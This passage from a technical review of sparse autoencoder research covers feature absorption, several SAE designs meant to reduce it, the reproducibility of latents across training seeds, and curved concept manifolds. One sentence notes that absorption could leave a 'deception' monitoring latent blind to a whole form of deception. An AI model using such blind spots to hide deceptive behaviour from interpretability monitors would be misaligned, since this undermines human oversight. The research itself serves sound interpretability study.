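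Chanin and colleagues confirmed the result with artificial data. They used four features in 50 dimensions, one present in 25 per cent of inputs and three in 5 per cent each. An SAE with four latents recovered all four features when they occurred independently. But when one of the rare features could occur only with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained both, which were a fifth of the inputs where it should have fired. The latents for the other two features stayed correct. All four feature directions were at right angles, so superposition can't have caused the exceptions.

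Absorption also occurs without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues found it in a BatchTopK SAE limited to an average of two active latents and trained on data with 12 features. With the probabilities they chose, an average of 2.14 features were present at a time, but absorbing the parent into the child lowers the number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit. The pressure to absorb features in such SAEs therefore depends on how tight the limit is, which fits the finding that allowing more active latents restored lost parents in the Gemini dictionaries. The Gemma Scope results are less encouraging, because the latents with high recall in high-L0 SAEs also had low precision.

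### Weak firing instead of silence

In the proof, the parent always has the same strength. When Chanin and colleagues let its strength vary, the SAE learned a compromise:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child latent always supplies about 0.78 of the parent direction, and the parent latent adds whatever is missing. The parent latent therefore does not activate when the parent's strength is below 0.78. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

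Variable activation strengths therefore make the problem less visible but don't remove it, although the theory of atomic features relies on them to separate concepts. The parent latent activates only weakly on most child inputs and not at all on the rest. It would seem to work for most of them if a reader counted any activation above zero, but for none if the reader ignored weak activations.

Absorption can also happen when the child sometimes occurs without the parent. When it did so 5 per cent of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00 on inputs with both. Absorption can therefore affect loosely nested concepts, such as "nurse" and "hospital", though less severely.

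### What a silent latent means

After absorption, a general latent's label can still be true of everything the latent fires on. For example, every word that activates the "starts with S" latent may start with S. But the concept can also be present when the latent doesn't fire. In the example with a parent in 10 per cent of inputs, the concept is present in about 2 per cent of the inputs that don't activate its latent.

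The errors behind that average all fall on inputs with the child, where the latent's recall is zero. Its recall on all other inputs is 100 per cent. Chanin and colleagues warn that this matters most when someone uses a latent to watch for biased or deceptive behaviour. If a common form of deception had its own latent, a general "deception" latent could miss that form every time while passing tests on other forms.

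The specific latent's label becomes incomplete too. A reader would label the latent for "short" with that word and would have no reason to add that it also encodes the word's first letter. To know whether an input contains a concept, the reader would have to know every latent that has absorbed it.

Absorption can also make interventions unreliable. Chanin and colleagues tried to change which first letter Gemma named by setting the correct letter's latent to zero and turning on another letter's latent. This often worked in the best SAEs, but results varied widely around the average, and Gemma's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because turning off the "starts with S" latent has no effect on a word that never activated it.

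Absorption affects concepts based on meaning as well as first letters. Bussmann and colleagues studied a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. Someone who examined only the larger SAE could conclude that the model doesn't treat "Lily" as a girl's name.

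### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues try to prevent absorption with Matryoshka SAEs. These put the latents in a fixed order and reconstruct each activation several times during training, for example once with only the first 2,048 latents, once with the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors, so the early latents have to be useful without the later ones, which favours general concepts.

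The example of p and c shows why this helps. Suppose the parent latent is in the first group and the child latent is in a later one. On a child input, the first group can reproduce only the parent latent's contribution, (1 − δ)p, so its squared error is 1 + δ². Absorption still doesn't affect the full reconstruction, but it raises the first group's squared error from 1 with no absorption (δ = 0) to 2 with full absorption (δ = 1).

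This protection disappears if parent and child are in the same group. Every reconstruction then includes either both latents or neither, so the loss doesn't penalize absorption, just as in an ordinary SAE. In the main experiment of Bussmann and colleagues, the five nested dictionaries had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. More than half of all latents were in the last group, which only the largest dictionary includes, so the loss didn't keep them from absorbing one another. Choosing the group sizes at random during training would avoid fixed boundaries, but they found that fixed sizes scored slightly better on Gemma.

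With an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE, and needed an average of one latent per letter instead of three. In the model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for female words that had no gaps, and separate latents for Lily and Sue. Most quality scores stayed the same or improved as Matryoshka dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while scores for other designs often got worse.

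The explained variance fell from 72 to 70 per cent, and training took about 50 per cent longer. These drawbacks are small for a tenfold reduction in absorption. But first letters are an easy case for this method because they are relevant to nearly every word. Their latents therefore probably belong to the first group, while the latents for single words come later. The benchmark doesn't test parent concepts that are themselves rare, such as a family of chemical compounds. Matryoshka SAEs also lost latents in the "yellow shovel" test, so a low absorption rate doesn't guarantee that a concept keeps its latents in other contexts.

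### A penalty on overlapping latents

Jin and colleagues keep the dictionary flat and add a penalty called C²R to the loss. For each latent, they find the latent with the most similar decoder direction. For each of the two, they take the square root of the sum of its squared activations over a batch of inputs. The penalty is the sum of these two values, multiplied by the squared cosine between the decoder directions.

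To see the effect, take a batch of 100 inputs, with the parent in ten of them and the child in two of those ten. All decoder directions have length 1:

| | Separate latents | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which the parent latent fires | 10 | 8 |
| Child latent's activation on its two inputs | 1 | 1.41 |
| Sum of all activations (L1) | 12 | 10.83 |
| Sum of the two lengths | √10 + √2 = 4.58 | √8 + 2 = 4.83 |
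| Squared cosine of the decoder directions | 0 | 0.5 |
| C²R penalty for the pair | 0 | 2.41 |

The L1 penalty favours absorption because it applies to each input separately. Adding two cases to a latent that already fires on eight increases its length only slightly, so the sum of lengths favours separate latents.

Jin and colleagues say their method has a theoretical guarantee, but the guarantee is conditional. The sum of lengths rises with absorption only above a certain level of absorption, which depends on how much more activation the parent has on its own than the child does. In the example, this level is δ = 1/3. Below it, the sum of lengths falls slightly as absorption increases, and only the cosine factor discourages absorption. In their trained SAEs, 88.1 per cent of 4,555 absorbing pairs were above the level. For the median ratio they report, the level is about 0.1.

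They compared four designs on Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 100, training each five times. The last column measures how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation. A score of 1 means the predictions don't change, and 0 means they are as poor as when the activation is set to zero.

| Design | Absorption rate | Latents per letter | Average cosine with the most similar latent | Prediction score |
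|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.19 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.10 | 0.962 |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.963 |

C²R cuts absorption by about two thirds without making predictions worse. Jin and colleagues write that it achieves the best absorption in this comparison, but Matryoshka SAEs have lower absorption in their results. They also argue that Matryoshka SAEs' lower absorption comes with less faithful reconstructions. In the table, Matryoshka SAEs score 0.002 worse than BatchTopK on reconstruction.

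It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from comparing activations across inputs. OrtSAE, an earlier design that penalises only the similarity of decoder directions, has almost the same absorption rate, and the uncertainty ranges that Jin and colleagues give for the two rates overlap. In the worked example, the two sums of lengths are also similar, and the penalty differs mainly because the cosine is zero in only one case.

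A penalty on similar directions is based on the assumption that separate concepts lie at right angles. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty could suppress legitimate latents whose directions are moderately similar. If a network stores related concepts, such as two kinds of bird, in similar directions, the penalty pushes their latents apart. Applying the penalty more broadly, to all pairs or regardless of cosine, reduced absorption further but made reconstructions significantly worse.

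### Choosing latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder computes all latents at once from the same activation. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses latents one at a time. It picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats with the remainder. After each step, the remainder is at right angles to the direction just chosen, so the next latent is chosen to fit what the last one left unexplained.

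Costa and colleagues designed this SAE for hierarchies in which parents are at right angles to their children but siblings can have similar directions. They tested it on artificial data with 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each. When siblings were only slightly similar, ordinary SAEs absorbed parents into children. A Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children separate, but gave siblings negative similarities that the true concepts didn't have. Only the matching-pursuit SAE recovered both relations, but it too failed when siblings were very similar.

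Matching pursuit alone doesn't rule out absorption. Suppose a dictionary has latents for p, c, and their combination, (p + c)/√2. On the input p + c, the combined latent has a fit of 1.41, compared with 1 for each of the others. Matching pursuit chooses the combined latent and stops, because that latent accounts for the whole input. The algorithm will keep parents active only if training doesn't produce such combined latents.

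In language models, training seems to produce the exceptions. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents each. The matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstructions but were significantly worse than ordinary TopK SAEs on both absorption and splitting. Their latents also scored lower on automated interpretation. The success on artificial data therefore didn't carry over to the benchmark that the other methods aim to improve on.

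Results for images are better. Costa and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. Ordinary SAEs mostly learned separate latents for images and text, while those using matching pursuit learned many that responded to both. Costa and colleagues suggest that once the first steps have removed what is specific to images or text, the remainder contains what the two have in common. That would bring a concept's image and text forms together in one latent, but preventing exceptions is a different problem.

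Choosing latents in sequence also means that a latent may be inactive even when its concept is present, because a latent chosen earlier already accounted for its part of the activation. Costa and colleagues built their SAE to test what a particular assumption about hierarchy would reveal, and don't present it as a better general design. They note that the assumption may fit badly where concepts have no hierarchy.

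### Latents with assigned parents

Cao and colleagues build the hierarchy into the SAE itself. In their Tree SAE, every latent below the top level has one assigned parent and can fire only if that parent fires. A parent therefore can't be completely silent on an input that activates one of its children. It could still fire very weakly, but the loss discourages this by also requiring the upper levels to reconstruct the activation on their own, as in a Matryoshka SAE.

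On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations more accurately than either Matryoshka or TopK SAEs. Their main drawback is dead latents, which never fire. A latent assigned to the wrong parent may never learn, so training periodically moves dead latents to parents whose inputs have large reconstruction errors. Halfway through training, it stops requiring a parent for any that are still dead. In one test, reassignment cut the share of dead latents in one level from 8 per cent to almost zero, but Cao and colleagues still list dead latents as a limitation.

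Two latents can fire together like parent and child without any connection in meaning. One latent in a Tree SAE fires mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". One of its children fires on Monday, which is also a time expression, but another fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", where the parent activates only weakly. A different latent, which has no clear meaning, fires on 20 per cent of all tokens and therefore looks like a parent of many others. Cao and colleagues found similar false pairs in TopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

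They therefore propose a second condition, that the decoder directions of both parent and child be similar to a probe trained to recognise the inputs on which the child fires. The time latent fails this test as a parent of "Republican" and "Democrat". But similarity alone isn't enough either, because the latent most similar to the Monday probe, apart from the Monday latent, fires on "Mon" and "Poly" and seems to represent prefixes for numbers. Only the two conditions together identify the time latent as the parent of the Monday latent.

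Tree SAEs had substantially more pairs that met both conditions than the other designs. The comparison somewhat favours tree SAEs, because Cao and colleagues wrote the conditions and designed the loss to satisfy them. Even so, some of the assigned pairs did not meet both conditions.

### Recovered or imposed hierarchies

For first letters, there is good evidence that the better SAEs recover something the network uses. The probe finds a "starts with S" direction without using an SAE, and the experiment with "short" shows that Gemma uses this direction even where the general latent doesn't fire. A latent that also fires on "short" therefore describes the network more accurately than one that doesn't.

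The evidence for other hierarchies is weaker. The false similarities between siblings in Matryoshka SAEs and the political latent under "time" in a Tree SAE come from the training methods. Each method also assumes a different kind of hierarchy. Matryoshka SAEs put the latents that reduce the error most in the first group, but these may not be the most general concepts. C²R assumes that separate concepts are at right angles, while matching pursuit allows siblings to be similar. These assumptions can't all be right for the same concepts.

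Another problem with a tree is that most concepts belong to several categories. "Short" starts with S, but it's also an adjective and a word about size. In a Tree SAE, a latent for "short" can have only one of these categories as its parent. The rule that a child fires only with its parent protects that category from being absorbed, but the "short" latent may still absorb the other two. Matryoshka SAEs and C²R don't have this restriction, since any number of general latents can fire alongside a specific one.

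For all of these methods except matching pursuit on images, the evidence that absorption has fallen in a real network comes from the same benchmark of 26 letters. Measuring absorption requires a probe trained on labelled examples. First letters are easy to label, and the probe then detects them better than any latent does. But researchers value SAEs mostly for finding concepts that nobody thought to label, and they can't yet measure how many exceptions remain for those concepts.

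## Do separate training runs find the same features?

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If a network had one true set of features and training always found it, two SAEs that differed only in their seeds would end up with the same latents in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of one feedforward block in Pythia-160M. Both SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

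To compare the dictionaries, they used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. They did this once with the encoder directions, which determine when a latent fires, and once with the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model from Meta, the figure was 30 per cent.

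Paulo and Belrose call the other latents orphans. Orphans had worse labels on average, but some had good ones. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model using this label predicted whether the latent would fire with 87 per cent accuracy on test passages. The second SAE did not learn this latent. Its partner there fired on characters inside longer words, and the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.10.

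The share of latents that are orphans in every comparison falls only slowly as more SAEs are trained. With nine runs, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one run were orphans in all eight comparisons with the others. If every latent had the same 58 per cent chance of being an orphan in each comparison, only about 1 per cent would be orphans in all eight. Some latents must therefore be much less likely to recur than others.

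### A reappearance rate for each latent

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each latent recurs across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active at a time. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 runs.

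Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. They found that 52 per cent of latents were stable and 10 per cent unstable. The other 38 per cent fall in neither group, although the researchers write that relatively few latents lie in the middle. Given the overall mean, these latents must reappear in roughly 60 per cent of runs on average.

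The researchers switched off random sets of stable or unstable latents and measured the effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's next-token predictions. Unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones), so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to both the reconstruction and the predictions. Firing frequency can't explain the difference, because four unstable latents together fire about 1.6 times as often as one stable latent. Activation strength may explain part of it, since the strongest activations mostly belong to stable latents. The test left out the 38 per cent of latents with intermediate stability.

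The labels of the two groups differ as well. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model label the latents and kept the labels that predicted activations well:

| | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| Labels containing "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| Labels containing "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| A typical label | the substring "Tro" at the start of words | the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose |

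After seeing 100 sorted examples, GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable latents by their labels alone with 88 per cent accuracy. Latents for meanings and grammatical patterns are more likely to recur than latents for spelling. But a label that mentions a substring isn't enough reason to dismiss a latent. There are many more stable latents overall, so about 740 of them had such a label, compared with about 400 unstable ones.

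### Different axes for the same space

An unstable latent could be noise, or it could be one of several equally good ways to describe something that every run finds. For example, we can describe a position on a map by its distance east and north, or by its distance north-east and north-west. Both pairs of axes cover the same plane.

In three dimensions, two sets of axes can describe the same space exactly and still fail the usual matching test completely. One set could be the length, width and height of a room, and the other could be the directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, which are also at right angles to each other. The point (1, 2, 2) in the first set is (4/3, 4/3, 7/3) in the second. No axis in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any axis in the other, so none of them match at a threshold of 0.7.

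Sparsity often settles which axes are better. Suppose most points lie on the three edges of the room that meet in the corner where the axes start. Each of those points takes only one number to describe with the first set of axes, but three with the second. The choice remains open only if both sets give equally sparse descriptions.

Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial case in which sparsity doesn't determine which latents an SAE learns. They generated activations in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the other 80 features almost every time, but the latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane was much more reproducible than the latents in it. Concepts that form curves or surfaces could cause the same ambiguity.

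GPT-2's unstable latents show signs of this too. In samples of equal size, their decoder directions effectively spanned 59 to 65 per cent of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for stable latents. The main directions of this region in one run also accurately described the unstable latents of other runs. Some of this overlap would occur by chance, because a region of about 450 dimensions would contain 59 per cent of the squared length of a random direction. But a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their decoder directions in one run worked about as well on other runs. This is better evidence, and it shows that unstable latents do occupy a recognisable region. Gerasimov and colleagues say this doesn't prove that every unstable latent results from an arbitrary choice of axes.

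### Why the figures differ

Published figures for agreement between runs range from a few per cent to over 90 per cent. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three runs for each of three settings of the number of active latents. They counted a latent as stable if its decoder direction had a match in both other runs. After training on 1 billion tokens, 64 per cent of latents were stable with 64 active, 56 per cent with 128, and 3 per cent with 256.

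The definitions explain part of the variation:

| Comparison | What counts as agreement | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues, GPT-2 | Decoder match in one other run | 94% |
| Lim and colleagues, Pythia-70M, k = 64 | Decoder match in both of two other runs | 64% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2, k = 64 | Decoder match in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 42% |

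A latent that reappears in 60 per cent of runs has a 36 per cent chance of appearing in both of two other runs. Under Lim and colleagues' definition, roughly 65 per cent of the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries would therefore count as stable. That is close to the 64 per cent for Pythia-70M, so the two results hardly conflict.

Requiring the encoder directions to match as well can greatly lower the share of latents that match. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on the MNIST digits. In one setting, 48 per cent of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7 per cent met the stricter condition of Paulo and Belrose. Requiring each latent to have its own partner matters less, as Gerasimov and colleagues found nearly the same matches with one-to-one pairing as with nearest neighbours.

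The design of the SAE also makes a difference. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, which helps to explain the 94 per cent that Leask and colleagues found with ReLU SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues compared designs on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
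| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct activations with several different numbers of active latents. The ReLU SAEs are the most stable but explain the least variance. The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents explains almost the same share of the variance as the TopK SAE with 32 and still has more stable latents, so lower accuracy doesn't fully explain the ReLU SAEs' stability. However, its descriptions are longer because it uses nearly three times as many active latents.

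All three teams found that TopK SAEs agree less when more latents are active. This seems to conflict with the results for Gemini embeddings, where more active latents helped to keep general concepts whole. But 128 active latents are only 4 per cent of the 3,072 dimensions of a Gemini embedding, while 256 are half of the 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M. When an SAE can use that many latents for each activation, many different dictionaries can probably reconstruct it well. With 256 active latents, 69 per cent of the Pythia-70M latents also never fired. Among those that fired regularly, about 16 per cent were stable, still far below the figures for smaller k.

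### The effect of longer training

Short training explains some of the lowest figures. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's strict condition. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of matching latents rose from 2 per cent after 5 million tokens to 17 per cent after 25 million and 29 per cent after 50 million. The reconstructions were already close to those of the fully trained SAE, so a good reconstruction does not show that the latents have stopped changing.

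Latents are matched to their counterparts before their directions settle. After only 5 million tokens, pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder gave the same counterpart for 67 per cent of latents. But such counterparts can have little in common. In a ReLU SAE, one latent for medical words had a counterpart that responded to mathematical expressions and code, with an average cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6.

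Longer training doesn't remove all the differences between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8 per cent.

Truly independent runs may also agree less than these studies suggest. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all trained every run on the same data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues say probably makes the dictionaries easier to match.

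### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of SAEs to find out which latents recur takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from six measurements on a single run: how often a latent fires, how strongly it fires, how much it improves the reconstruction, two encoder parameters, and how close its neighbours are. The last measurement, neighbour crowding, is the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and the ten most similar directions in the same dictionary.

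Accuracy here is the chance that a random stable latent gets a higher score than a random unstable one, so guessing gives 0.5. At k = 64, all six measurements together gave 0.869, crowding alone gave 0.816, and firing frequency alone gave 0.610. These figures leave out latents that had a match in only one of the two other runs, and those latents are probably the hardest to classify.

A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models as predictors fitted on those models did. On GPT-2, it scored 0.772 when the researchers rescaled the measurements to GPT-2's averages and spreads, but 0.414, which is worse than guessing, when they didn't. A predictor fitted on GPT-2 itself scored 0.823.

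Lim and colleagues found that crowded latents were more stable, although they had expected them to be less stable because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in choosing directions. One explanation is that a crowded region makes it easier to find some direction above the threshold, whether or not it belongs to the same latent. To check this, they compared when the latents fired. The activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of the second-best matches had a correlation of at most 0.03. The agreement was strongest in the most crowded regions, so the matches there are real.

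Lim and colleagues prefer the explanation that crowded regions hold important concepts, which every run has to represent. But the crowded latents could also be fragments of a single concept. In the Gemini dictionaries, latents for words starting with "a" were more similar to one another when the general latent had broken up than when it was whole. If every run breaks up a concept the same way, the fragments will be crowded and stable.

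### Direction, firing and effect

Lim and colleagues needed this check because two latents can be the same in one respect and different in another. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) distinguishes three kinds of similarity. Decoder similarity is the cosine between the latents' decoder directions. Activation similarity measures how much the latents fire together. For activations h and g, it is the average of h × g, divided by the square root of the product of the averages of h² and g². Causal similarity compares how removing each latent changes the network's output.

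They prove that decoder and activation similarity can be completely unrelated, even in SAEs with perfect reconstructions. Suppose a feature lies along a single direction and varies in strength. One latent could fire when the strength is at most 2 and another when it is above 2. Both have the same decoder direction, so their decoder similarity is 1, but they never fire together, so their activation similarity is 0.

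Two latents can also activate identically but have different decoder directions. If two features have perpendicular directions and always occur together with the same strength, a latent for one and a latent for the other have a decoder similarity of 0 and an activation similarity of 1. A reader who compared only the examples that activate each latent most strongly would give both latents the same label.

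Causal similarity can differ from both. For example, if u and v are perpendicular and have length 1, two latents with directions u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so they would match almost perfectly by the usual threshold. But if the later layers depend only on v, removing one latent changes the output in the opposite direction to removing the other.

Similar directions and similar contexts often go together, as the correlation of 0.90 shows. Zhang and Wang found an exception within a single SAE, where the latents for "the" and for "its" and "whose" have similar directions but different contexts. No one has checked whether the latents matched across seeds in these studies also have the same effect on the output, which Lim and colleagues list as a limitation.

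Matches can also be partial. Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, a method for moving quantities from one set of places to another while keeping the total distance, weighted by the amount moved, as small as possible. Here the quantity is each latent's energy, its average squared activation, measured as a share of its dictionary's total. The method moves energy from the latents of one dictionary to those of the other, and latents that fire together count as close. It can split one latent's energy among several latents in the other dictionary.

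This method was applied to SAEs for a very small model trained on children's stories. Two latents from different runs both fired mainly on "mom", "dad" and "my". The first sent 99 per cent of its energy to the second, but this made up only 55 per cent of the energy the second received. The first latent therefore has a clear counterpart, but the second also corresponds to other latents, which a yes-or-no match would not show.

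The same method shows where dictionaries differ. In SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-160M and a larger model trained on children's stories, the weakest latents, which carry 10 per cent of the energy, accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the total difference. The strongest, which carry half the energy, accounted for only 16 to 29 per cent. This fits the finding that stable latents carry most of the signal, and it is based on when latents fire instead of on their directions.

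### What agreement proves

If separate runs find the same latent, it is not an accident of one run's starting point. This agreement also depends on what the network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared.

But a latent that appears across runs can combine several concepts or fail to fire on some examples of its concept, because all the runs minimize the same loss function. If learning "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square" gives the lowest loss by using fewer active latents, an SAE will learn it with any seed. Absorption is just as repeatable, because it lowers the loss whenever one concept occurs only with another.

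Disagreement is also hard to interpret because it can have more than one cause. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on part of the data will eventually learn the same latents as one trained on all of it if both minimise the same loss, have enough data and come close to the lowest possible loss, and if only one set of latents achieves that lowest loss. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to SAEs not getting close enough to the lowest loss, since training can stop at many different local minima. The shared regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found suggest that more than one set of latents achieves the lowest loss. A better training algorithm could fix the problem of local minima, but the problem of multiple solutions would remain even with perfect training.

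A conclusion about the network may hold across training runs even if the latents differ. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations. The average cosine similarity between matched latents from different SAE seeds was only about 0.35, but a measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable across separately trained networks. Claims about a particular latent need more agreement across runs than claims about the whole dictionary.

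### Training for agreement

Restricting what an SAE can learn can increase agreement between training runs. Jedryszek and Crook penalise the squared size of the SAE's weights. They also fix the length of each decoder direction at 1, so the penalty affects only the encoder. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of latents that met the strict condition across three seeds from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent.

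These percentages count only latents that are still in use, and the penalty eliminates most latents. At k = 40, the number in use fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared latents went from at most about 330 (under 2 per cent of 16,384) to about 600 (35 per cent of 1,699), while the number of other latents fell by more than 90 per cent. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an SAE with about 1,500 latents and no penalty would learn similar features, but they didn't test this.

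They also tested steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the activations while the model writes. A language model judged whether this made the text more closely related to the latent's label. The success rate was 6.3 per cent for the ordinary SAE and 13.0 per cent for the SAE with the penalty. However, they tested only latents with valid labels, which were all 300 in the ordinary SAE's sample but only 185 of 300 in the other. Counting the unlabelled latents as failures would lower the rate with the penalty to 8.0 per cent.

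Reweighting the reconstruction error can also help. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave more weight to directions along which activations vary little, latents became more stable, but the explained variance fell substantially.

They had more success combining runs. They pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 latents with the highest reappearance rates. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Its score on automated interpretation rose from 0.818 to 0.850, and single latents classified text slightly better. On two tests of whether removing latents changes only the intended concept, it scored slightly lower (0.258 instead of 0.269, and 0.090 instead of 0.107).

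A pooled dictionary requires several training runs, though not many. It also lost some stability during the brief training, as some latents moved towards directions that reappear less often across runs. This suggests that those directions help to reconstruct the activations even though other runs learn different ones.

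## Are some concepts curves or surfaces that no single feature can hold?

Latents from separate training runs can cover the same region of activation space but divide it differently. One possible reason is that some concepts are not single directions. Temperature, for example, takes many values in a fixed order, and a network might place them along a curve. Researchers call a curve or surface of this kind a manifold. Each latent contributes only one direction, so a single latent can't follow a curve.

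### From weekdays to character counts

The best-known example is the circle of weekdays that *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found at many but not all layers of the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers also found the circle through an SAE, by grouping latents with similar decoder directions. Mistral's weekday activations formed a clear circle when projected onto the plane of one group. The SAE therefore contained the circle, but only as a group of latents.

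Other concepts form different shapes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B many versions of sentences such as "They are 40 years old" and applied PCA to the activations at layer 19. Ages and temperatures lay in order along open curves, years along a helix, and colours on a bowl-shaped surface organised by hue and lightness.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to add up their lengths. It represents the running character count on a curved manifold, and families of latents each cover part of that curve. Gurnee and colleagues compare these latents to place cells, neurons in an animal's brain that each fire when it is in a particular place.

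### Steering along a curve

A curve could appear in the activations without affecting the output. To check this, Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in small steps from the average for one temperature range to the average for the next. The model's probabilities for words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly along the way.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared curved paths with straight ones. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted another curve through the model's normal output probabilities. They then steered from one answer to another, either along the activation curve or in a straight line, and added up how far the outputs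 strayed from the normal ones:

| Concept | Deviation, curved path | Deviation, straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the curved path kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to normal than the straight path did. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, because the path leaves the curve on which the days lie. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, for example, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from the activation for any day.

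Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards from the output, searching for activations that would move it smoothly from one answer to another. For weekdays, the resulting paths matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines. The values for ages were only 0.47 and 0.24.

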